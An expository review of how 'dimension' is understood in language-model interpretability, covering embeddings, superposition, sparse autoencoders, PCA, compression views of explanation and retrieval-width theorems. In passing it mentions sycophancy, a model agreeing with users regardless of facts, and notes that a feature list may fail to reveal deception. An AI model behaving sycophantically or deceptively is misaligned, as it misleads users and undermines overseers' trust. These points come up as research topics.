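# Dimensionality and interpretability in language models: interpretable coordinates versus dense embeddings

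## Vectors, coordinates and the several meanings of dimension

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words. It cannot work on words directly, so it converts them into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and every later step is arithmetic on those lists. Interpretability research tries to explain that arithmetic. Many researchers hope to re-express the vectors in a few coordinates whose meaning a person can state in words. Others reply that models perform well because their vectors have so many entries, and that a short readable list would lose much of what makes them useful. Researchers on both sides use the word "dimension", often with different meanings.

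### From text to vectors

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a starting vector and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the vector to take account of the context. This produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer (*Less is More*, 2025). Qwen3-8B, the main model examined in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 720 hidden states, or almost three million numbers.

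An embedding is a vector that represents a word, a sentence or a document. One way to get a sentence embedding is to pool the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, usually after further training that moves the embeddings of texts with similar meanings closer together. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle that the closer two vectors are, the more similar the two texts are. Search and clustering programs depend on this principle.

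A vector's width is the number of entries it has. Text embeddings typically have widths of 768 to 4,096. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) tested models whose embeddings have widths of 1,024, 3,584 and 4,096 in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, and those in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) range from 2,048 to 4,096.

Width is easy to confuse with over-parameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than a model needs to fit its training data. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, whereas the vectors change with every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a program's instructions and the vectors to the contents of its memory. A model with more weights can have a smaller width. Among Tsukagoshi and Sasano's models, gte-Qwen2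 has 7.6 billion weights and a width of 3,584, while E5-mistral has 7.1 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Wider vectors do need larger weight matrices, so width and the number of weights tend to grow together within one family of models. But even if networks learn better with surplus weights, it takes a further argument to show that their vectors must be wide.

### Four words on two axes

Suppose a model stored each word as a vector with two entries, the first recording whether the word is plural and the second whether it refers to a female person. Anyone could read these vectors. If we rotate the plane by 30 degrees around the origin, each new entry is a mixture of the old ones. The first becomes 0.87 × plural − 0.50 × female, and the second becomes 0.50 × plural + 0.87 × female.

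| Word | Plural | Female | First entry after rotation | Second entry after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| girl | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| girls | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

The distances between words are unchanged. "Boy" and "boys" are still 1 apart, and "boy" and "girls" are still 1.41 apart, so a program that ranks words by closeness gives the same results as before. But neither new entry corresponds to a property we can name. On the first, "girls" falls between "boy" and "boys", and no ordinary property of words puts them in that order. The vectors became unreadable because the axes changed, while the number of dimensions stayed at two.

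The rotation also preserves all the information. Multiplying the entries for "girls" by 0.87 and 0.50 respectively and adding the products recovers the plural score of 1. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) contrasts rotation with projection, which drops coordinates and loses the information they held.

Real models are much like the rotated table. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible linear transformation to the word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, changes the entries but not the model's behavior. Training should therefore not favor any one set of axes. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that, in practice, each training run produces an embedding space with a random orientation.

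In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, the vectors passed between blocks can be rotated without changing the output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on this theorem, which works because RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by its length, and rotation doesn't change length. LayerNorm, an older step, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to fix this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and conjectures that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation of their hidden states. The largest model in that work is Pythia-70m, which is tiny by present standards.

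The argument does not hold inside the layers, where the network applies an activation function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, to each entry separately. This makes the existing axes different from all others, so rotating the vectors just before the function would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. It makes sense to ask what a neuron means, though the answer may be several unrelated things.

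If word vectors are hard to interpret only because of the choice of axes, a suitable rotation should fix the problem. Dufter and Schütze (2019) tried this on existing word vectors in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*. They took a list of words labelled positive or negative and looked for the direction along which words with opposite labels differ most and words with the same label differ least. This direction is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the differences between word pairs, so finding it requires no trial-and-error training. They then rotated the space so that this direction became the first axis. For English words outside the training list, positions on the new axis agreed with the sentiment dictionary's ranking at a Kendall correlation of 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For how concrete or abstract a word is,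 the correlation was 0.60.

So a readable axis existed, and it could be found without losing information. However, the method needs a labelled list for each property, and the remaining axes are still as hard to interpret as before.

### Features, superposition and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input, such as "plural" or "female", that a model represents, often as a direction in its hidden states. This definition is loose. Olah objects to calling every function of the input a feature, because a detector for "car or cat" would then count as much as a detector for cars. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively prefer to define features as the properties that would each get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

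Rotation can give every feature its own axis only if there are no more features than entries. If the two-entry vectors above also had to store a third feature, "royal", its direction would overlap with at least one of the others, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. Reading off "royal" would then also pick up some "plural" or some "female". Storing more features than a vector has entries, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition.

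Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in small networks that had to store five features in a vector with two entries and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. The networks stored additional features in overlapping directions when features were rarely active, because two rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere.

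Each entry of the rotated table responds to both features, but this is not superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with a similar example, in which a 45-degree rotation mixes two features on every axis but leaves their directions at right angles. Under the paper's definition, superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the feature values. After a rotation, one can get readable coordinates by turning the axes back, without adding any coordinates. Under superposition, giving each feature its own coordinate requires more coordinates than the model's vector has entries.

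A longer vector is still manageable if most of its entries are zero. A vector is dense when most of its entries are non-zero for most inputs, and sparse when few are non-zero for any one input, however many entries it has. The simplest sparse representation is the bag-of-words, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary and records which words occur in the text. Sentence embeddings from neural networks are dense. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns dense vectors into sparse ones by rewriting each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list.

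### Four counts

The different senses of "dimension" can give very different numbers for the same collection of texts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible topics, and each text deals with exactly one, more strongly or less. A model stores each text as a vector of 100 entries by giving the 1,000 topics overlapping directions. The width is 100, and nearly all of the entries are non-zero for any text. If the vectors are rewritten with one coordinate per topic, the dictionary size, which is the total number of coordinates available to the representation, is 1,000. The number of active coordinates, those that are non-zero for a given text, is one, compared with about 100 in the original vectors.

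The fourth count, intrinsic dimension, is also one here under either description. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, define it as the number of locally independent directions along which the vectors vary. The vector for a text in the imaginary collection can vary only along the line of its topic. Intrinsic dimension is a property of a cloud of points, not of a single vector, and it depends on distances, which rotation preserves.

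Researchers estimate the dimension of a set of points from how close together the points lie. One common method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. When points are scattered evenly along a line, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2. In ten dimensions the median ratio is only 1.07, because volume grows so fast with distance that many points lie at nearly the same distance. Researchers then infer the dimension from the observed ratios.

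The estimates are usually far below the width. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) puts the intrinsic dimension of embeddings with 768 entries at between 4 and 32 for machine-written variations on a medical text. The absolute figures may be too low. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) ran their estimator on random vectors that truly varied in 300 directions, and it returned 130. Real word vectors of the same width scored between 13 and 25, so the gap between intrinsic dimension and width is real even if the estimates are too low. The estimates also depend on the sample. In Osman and colleagues' tests, nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when the researchers gave both classes the same number of different words.

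A collection with a low intrinsic dimension may also need a long list of readable coordinates. The imaginary collection has an intrinsic dimension of one, but describing all of it takes at least 1,000 topic names.

The table compares four kinds of representation on these counts. For the sparse ones, width is the full length of the vector, including zeros.

| Representation | Width | Intrinsic dimension | Dictionary size | Active coordinates |
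|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | one entry per vocabulary word | depends on the texts | same as width | the different words in the text |
| Dense sentence embedding (E5-mistral, in Tsukagoshi and Sasano) | 4,096 | about 13 to 51, depending on the task prompt | no named coordinates | nearly all 4,096 |
| Yes/no question embedding | 213 to 13,914 | no estimate | same as width | the questions with the answer "yes" |
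| Sparse autoencoder | 65,536 | no estimate | same as width | a small share for any one token |

Each entry in a yes/no question embedding is the answer to a question such as "Is the article about sports?". The range in the table comes from *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, in which Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built four sets of questions, from general to specific. An embedding that serves a single purpose can be far shorter. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), 29 questions predicted brain responses to language better than an older interpretable set of 985 features did. The sparse autoencoder in the table comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied it to hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. Its vectors have more entries than the hidden states do, as is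 usual for the method.

The number that matters to a reader trying to explain a particular result differs somewhat from all four counts. Sun and colleagues call it the cognitive load. To explain why two texts count as similar, a person looks at the questions whose answer is "yes" for both texts. In their tests on sentence pairs, there were 449 of these on average. A bag-of-words reduced the figure to 6 but was much less accurate. Oda and colleagues lower the load without changing the embedding, by showing the reader one general question in place of several specific ones.

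Both the question embeddings and the sparse autoencoder compute their coordinates from a dense vector that a neural network has already produced. However many coordinates they have, they cannot contain information about the text that the dense vector lacks, and they may well contain less. When interpretable coordinates replace a dense vector, the benefit to a person depends on the cognitive load and on whether the coordinates' stated meanings are true. The model performs worse on the tasks that the dense vector served.

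## Why understanding a model is described as reducing its dimensions

People who describe interpretability as dimensionality reduction usually argue that nobody can picture a space of thousands of dimensions, that a space that large is too big to explore, or that a good explanation is short. Only the first argument is a reason to use fewer dimensions. The second is a reason to use vectors whose parts a reader can understand separately, and the third is a reason to use a shorter description. Doing either can mean using more coordinates.

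### Picturing the space

Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it"* that we can understand a space of thousands of dimensions intuitively only after translating it into human terms, which usually means three dimensions at most. We grasp spaces of up to three dimensions by relating them to physical objects, but a space of thousands of dimensions has no physical counterpart.

Offert thinks this translation impedes understanding as well as enabling it, because it is already an interpretation. For example, at most four points in three dimensions can all be the same distance from one another. If a model represents five topics as equally unrelated, any three-dimensional plot must show some pairs as closer than others, and viewers will look for meaning in the difference. Offert notes that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits this distortion, but its guarantee for distances within a large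 collection holds only if we keep far more than three dimensions.

Even a single dimension can mislead if its label is wrong. Offert discusses a network that Yahoo built to separate pornographic images from those safe to view at work. Gabriel Goh generated images that the network scored as least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Pornography has no obvious opposite, so the label did not convey what a low score meant. Goh concluded that the landscapes most likely came from the safe examples used in training.

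Offert also argues that distances tend to lose their meaning in high-dimensional spaces. This is true of random points. If we draw every entry from the same bell curve, the distances between pairs of points typically vary by about 42% of their average in three dimensions but only about 1% in 4,096 dimensions, so all the points are almost equally far apart. Trained embeddings, which have low intrinsic dimension, are not scattered like this, and search programs rank them by distance with good results.

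The argument is weak where it assumes that understanding requires a picture. A doctor can read a medical record with 200 entries without imagining a 200-dimensional space, because each entry means something by itself. Our reliance on visual intuition is a good reason to draw plots in two or three dimensions, but it doesn't show that a model's vectors must be that short for people to understand them.

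### The curse of dimensionality

The volume of a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality and usually describe it as an obstacle to learning, because training examples cover only a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. Olah argues that every approach to interpretability must overcome it too. Nobody can find out what a model does by checking every possible input. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token inputs has 95 digits.

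One option is to study toy networks with few inputs. Another is to examine the model's behavior only near one input, as researchers do when they highlight the parts of an image that most affected its classification. Olah looks for a third option in reverse engineering, where programmers work out how software functions without its source code. A program also has an astronomical number of possible inputs, but its finite code describes what it does with all of them. In the same way, a network's weights are a finite description of what the network does with every input.

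To read the code, however, a programmer has to know what it operates on. An instruction to add 5 to x means little until we know what x stands for. A computer's memory is also a high-dimensional space, and programmers make sense of it by dividing it into variables that they can understand one at a time. Olah proposes dividing hidden states in the same way. This removes no dimensions, but it greatly reduces how much a reader has to learn. A program with 100 variables of ten possible values each has 10^100 possible states, but a reader only has to learn what the 100 variables mean.

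Olah considers this division more important than modularity, the organisation of a program into separate routines. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but Olah finds the idea of a program without coherent variables in its memory "terrifying". Researchers cannot avoid this problem in most networks. Transformers that consist only of attention layers are an exception, because researchers can describe most of their operations directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

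Olah doubts that studying only the inputs that actually occur helps enough, though he was once invested in this approach. Sensible sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings of tokens, and realistic images are a tiny fraction of all arrangements of pixels. These inputs lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, called the data manifold. Even so, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side, and each possibility is another direction in which a realistic image can vary.

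Embeddings are hard to interpret even though researchers measure low intrinsic dimensions in them. If the intrinsic dimension were 20, dividing each direction into only ten steps would give 10^20 regions, which would take more than three trillion years to inspect at one per second. The 20 directions can also differ from one region to the next, and none of them is labeled.

Olah's remedy works only if a reader can understand the variables one at a time. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) call this condition "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, we understand "big blue ball" by understanding "big", "blue" and "ball". If the 768 entries of a GPT-2 hidden state have meaning only in combination, a reader would have to consider 294,528 pairs,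 and far more groups of three or more.

We can understand each part of a system without understanding how the parts work together. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the divide-and-conquer strategy of much of explainable AI fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which still takes networks apart but tries to reverse-engineer their computations, and so has to explain how the parts interact.

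### Explanation as compression

The third argument starts from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that we understand a set of observations when we can express it more concisely and still reproduce it or predict new cases. For example, an equation and a starting position can generate a table of a pendulum's positions, however long the table is. Purely random data has no regularities, so we can't shorten it, and there is nothing in it to understand. It seems to follow that we should prefer the shorter of two equally accurate explanations.

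Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, however, that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Which kind of compression helps depends on what concepts the reader already has and what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to nudge a model's behavior but would be useless to someone who has to guarantee its safety.

It is tempting to equate a shorter explanation with fewer dimensions, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the two can come apart. They measure an explanation by the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. To send a sparse vector, we need only say which coordinates are active and how strongly. The cost is at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits, where L is the number of active coordinates, B is the number of bits per value, and D is the dictionary size. The logarithm is the cost of picking out one coordinate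 from the dictionary. They apply this to GPT-2, using a sparse autoencoder that another researcher had trained on one of its layers:

| | Original hidden state | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates available | 768 | 25,000 |
| Coordinates to send for one token | 768 | 65 |
| Bits for each coordinate sent | 7 | 21.6 |
| Bits for one token | 5,376 | 1,405 |

The sparse description is about a quarter as long as the dense one, although it draws on more than 30 times as many coordinates. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, since its version accounts for only 93% of the variance in the hidden states. The receiver also needs the list of 25,000 directions, which takes about 134 million bits at seven bits per number. The shorter descriptions save that many bits after roughly 34,000 tokens. For a computer processing a large body of text, the list's added length is negligible,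 but a human reader still has 25,000 meanings to look up.

Even the number of active coordinates is an imperfect guide to description length. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 10% of inputs. With one coordinate per feature, 0.20 coordinates are active on average and the description takes 0.94 bits. An autoencoder could instead learn three coordinates: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. This lowers the average to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.95 bits. If the two features occurred together in 8% of inputs, the three-coordinate version would be clearly shorter, at 0.69 bits, so a separate coordinate for a combination shortens the description only when the combination is common.

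Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared versions that reconstructed the images equally well. In versions with few coordinates, many of them active, the coordinates stood for small fragments of digits. When there were many coordinates but few were active, they came close to standing for whole digits, as if the autoencoder had memorised examples. The version with the shortest description fell between these two, and its coordinates looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This supports the link between short descriptions and meaningful coordinates, but handwritten digits are far simpler than language.

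Counting bits also leaves out the reader's limitations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which builds a formal theory on the same principle, acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity and so are poor models of people. Experiments are needed to determine whether shorter explanations help people.

### What principal component analysis finds

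Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most familiar method of reducing dimensions. It starts with a collection of vectors, such as the hidden states at one layer for many tokens, and subtracts their average. The first principal component is the direction in which the vectors have the greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Vectors with n entries have n components, as *RAVEL* (2024) explains, so using all of them only rotates the vectors and loses no information. An analyst reduces the dimensions by keeping the first few components and dropping the rest.

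Nothing in this procedure refers to meaning. Take the words "boy", "boys", "girl" and "girls" again, with one entry for plural and one for female. If all four words are equally common, the points are spread equally in every direction, and PCA has no reason to choose the readable axes over any rotation of them. Now suppose that "boy" and "girls" each make up 40% of the text and the other two words 10% each. The table shows the words' positions before subtracting the average:

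| Word | Share of text | Plural | Female | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| girl | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| girls | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

An analyst might well keep only the first component, since it holds 80% of the variance. But this component mixes plural and female equally, so it puts "boys" and "girl" at the same point. After this reduction from two dimensions to one, we can no longer read off either property.

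In real models, one component can dominate for reasons that have little to do with content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 65,705 vectors from 88 articles. The first component accounts for 5% of the variance in the initial embeddings and 93% a few layers later, so someone who judged these middle layers by variance would conclude that they have essentially one dimension. In untrained copies of the model, its share stays between roughly 3% and 5% throughout. In the trained model, its share falls back to 6% after the final normalisation step, before the model makes its prediction.

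The components can be hard to name. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. The researchers looked up which output tokens the top ten components favored in three models. At one end, the components favored words such as "reasoning" and "rationale". At the other, they favored words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "correct", mixed with fragments of computer code with no apparent connection to sycophancy.

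PCA also forces its components to be at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, observes that features often overlap or correlate, and that much of what matters in hidden states depends on context in ways that variance doesn't capture. The review cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a model's output. PCA can beat sparse autoencoders at finding where a model stores some information, but it generally trails simple methods that learn from labelled examples, which have an advantage because the labels identify the property to look for.

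Even if variance were a perfect guide to meaning, PCA would have a more basic limitation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dimensionality reduction cannot return more directions than the vector has entries. Under superposition, therefore, PCA cannot give each feature its own direction, so researchers who want to take networks apart have turned to methods that add coordinates. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They compare their method to singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA that splits a weight matrix into simple pieces, but they allow more pieces than singular value decomposition could produce.

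*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, argues that the principal components found by PCA are meaningful. The study kept only the first few components at a given layer, set the rest to zero and measured how much the predictions suffered. It argues that if the components were meaningless, a network relying on a subset of them should do much worse. However, this tests the components only as a group. Rotating the retained components among themselves would not change the predictions, so good predictions show that a small space is enough, but not that any single axis in it has a meaning.

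*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) seems right in claiming that PCA is a sensible first step when the dominant directions carry a clear signal, because it can suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

### Whether a short and faithful description exists

All of this assumes that a model has a true description short enough to read. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That is a compression of at least a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they argue, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

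Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models to the weather and the brain, where huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry about what a summary leaves out, because much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the cases where something dangerous happens.

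Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a version of this trade-off. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. They measure the difficulty of a task by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. Ignoring smaller terms, their theorem is:

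surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct output, so it is low when the model predicts well. A completely faithful explanation of a good model on a complex task must therefore be long.

The theorem is less restrictive where the outputs are partly random. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model gives heads and tails equal chances, and one line explains it completely. The surprise term accounts for all 1,000 bits. Nobody knows how much of the complexity of language comes from this kind of randomness, because there is no general way to compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that good language models have no short, complete explanation, which they find plausible because programs failed to produce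 good text until models became very large.

Complete faithfulness is a strict standard. The main theorem of *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) is that any explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. A single disagreement among all possible inputs would satisfy the theorem, and few readers would object to an explanation with only one. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for a given purpose, and leave the limits of partly faithful explanations to future work.

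Bushnaq and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off, and their experiment gives some idea of how much faithfulness is lost. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. To test this, they searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal would most disturb the model's predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predictions are unchanged. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, so the components left out of the short description can still matter. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that such damaging combinations are exceedingly rare, and that a much shorter, mostly faithful description is usually worth having, though they would like it to be more robust. The test also concerns unusual removals of components,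 so it doesn't measure how faithful the description would be on the unusual inputs that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

Not all interpretability researchers demand that an explanation fit in a single paragraph. Olah warns readers not to expect short explanations and thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program. An operating system is also far too big to hold in one's head, but people understand it piece by piece. On this view, explanations of each piece and of particular results should be short, but the account of the whole model can be very long.

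Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. This is a good reason to keep trying, but the shortest accurate description of a network's behavior may still be enormous, even though we can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment. Potts concedes that current approaches may not deliver the insights we need.

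Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down family of methods called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They commonly summarise a trait by a single direction, which replaces thousands of entries with one readable score. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject a complete inventory of a model's parts, but they don't object to using a few well-chosen coordinates. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly recommends looking for the right coarse level of description. It treats the training of a network as a complex system and suggests that some of the resulting opacity may be irreducible.

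### Whether models consist of nameable features

There is good evidence that language models represent many features as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is a much broader and more doubtful claim. It holds that all of a model's computation uses such features, and that each feature has a meaning we can state on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely.

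One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single feature. "Poodle" could be a separate feature from "dog" or a variety of it. Listing more features doesn't settle this. If a model stores three colors and three shapes separately, six coordinates describe all the colored shapes. An autoencoder with nine coordinates could give each combination its own, but the longer list would hide the fact that color and shape vary independently.

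Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, many programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A model could contain many such variables, each a direction in its hidden states, and a researcher who looked only at which texts make one of them large would probably not recognise it.

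Other knowledge may have no coordinate at all. A chess program can rank one move above another because the first did better in a search of thousands of continuations. The program stores the ranking somewhere, but it need not store a reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing the rule anywhere. Offert raises a related problem for word embeddings. When a program answers "what is to woman as king is to man?" by adding and subtracting vectors, the result may be a point between words, which we can describe only by listing the words nearby.

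How much these objections matter depends on how we use the list of features. If a researcher finds a direction that tracks deception and shows that changing it changes the model's behavior, that result is useful even if much of the model remains unexplained. But concluding that a model is honest because no feature on the list indicates deception requires the strong hypothesis to be true, since the deception might depend on something the list cannot contain.

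Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their program rests on an assumption of this kind. They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. The weaker form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can nonetheless understand most of a model's important behavior, given enough time and good explanations. They consider some such principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that it is true, and they call on others to formalise it and try to prove it.

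## Mathematical limits on small representations

Even if we could name every feature in a model, a short list of coordinates might not be enough to do what the model does. The clearest proofs concern search, because the task is easy to state. Given a query, a program must rank the relevant documents above all the others.

### How wide a search embedding must be

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) analyses the usual retrieval design, in which a model gives every document and every query a vector of length 1. The program scores each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's (the sum of the products of matching entries) and returns the k documents with the highest scores.

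How many entries do the vectors need if every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query? The analysis also requires a margin, γ. The lowest-scoring relevant document must beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. The theorem is:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here d is the width, n is the number of documents and C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof counts how many query vectors can fit into the space:

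1. Take two different sets, S and T. Pick a document that is only in S, with vector a, and one that is only in T, with vector b. The query for S must score a at least 2γ above b, and the query for T must score b at least 2γ above a.
2. Add the two conditions. The dot product of (query for S − query for T) with (a − b) is at least 4γ.
3. Since a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the two queries are at least 2γ apart.
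4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There is one query for each set, so C(n, k) cannot exceed this number. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

For 1,000 documents, sets of two and a margin of 0.1, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Dividing the natural logarithm of that number, 13.1, by the natural logarithm of 11, 2.4, gives about 5.5, so the vectors need at least 6 entries. At the same margin, the minimum for a million documents and sets of 100 is 425. The minimum rises slowly with the number of documents, reaching 713 for sets of 100 from a billion documents, but almost in proportion to the size of the sets. Sets of 1,000 from a million documents need at least 3,296 entries.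 Weller and colleagues say that most embeddings for web-scale search have under 1,000 entries and that the largest in research have about 4,096.

These numbers look large because twenty yes/no questions are enough to single out one item in a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). But twenty readable properties could give every item its own description and still make a poor search index. If each search specifies "yes", "no" or "either" for each property, there are 3^20 possible searches, or about 3.5 billion. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, so most pairs are not the exact result of any search.

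We can also read the theorem as a count of yes/no answers. Specifying one set of 100 among a million items takes about 1,468 answers. With a margin of 0.1, each entry of the query vector can convey at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, so the vector again needs at least 425 entries. Being able to return any set of 100 items takes far more entries than identifying a single item.

### How much depends on the margin

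If we drop the margin, the limit almost disappears. Weller and colleagues cite a 1985 result that about 2k entries are enough to retrieve any k documents, however many documents there are. For pairs, we can number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial in t. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, we use −(t − 3)²(t − 7)², which is zero for those two documents and negative for all others. The vectors leave out the constant term, but this shifts every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The same method works for any other pair, so four entries are enough.

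This construction requires very precise numbers. The last entry for document 1,000 is a trillion, and once we scale the vectors to length 1, the scores differ only minutely. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate a margin that a similar construction guarantees in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* For pairs from 1,000 documents, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while an ordinary 32-bit number is accurate to about seven digits.

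Bangachev and colleagues prove that the best possible margin γ for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k) at any width. For sets of 100, this is about 0.05. Document vectors at right angles to one another achieve this margin, because a query pointing equally towards all 100 documents in a set scores 0.1 with each and 0 with every other document. The figure of 425 therefore assumes a margin of 0.1, which no embedding can achieve for sets of 100. At 0.05, the same formula gives 335.

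That is a minimum, and the true requirement may be higher. Bangachev and colleagues show that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible. They don't determine the constant of proportionality, so their result doesn't give an exact width. It helps explain why embeddings with 768 entries work well for searching 20 million passages, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents and typical queries have few right answers.

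If the right answer to a query could be any subset of the documents, the vectors would need almost as many entries as there are documents. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a proof that vectors cannot separate every possible subset once the number of documents exceeds the number of entries per vector plus one, so a million documents would need vectors with 999,999 entries. In two dimensions, for example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

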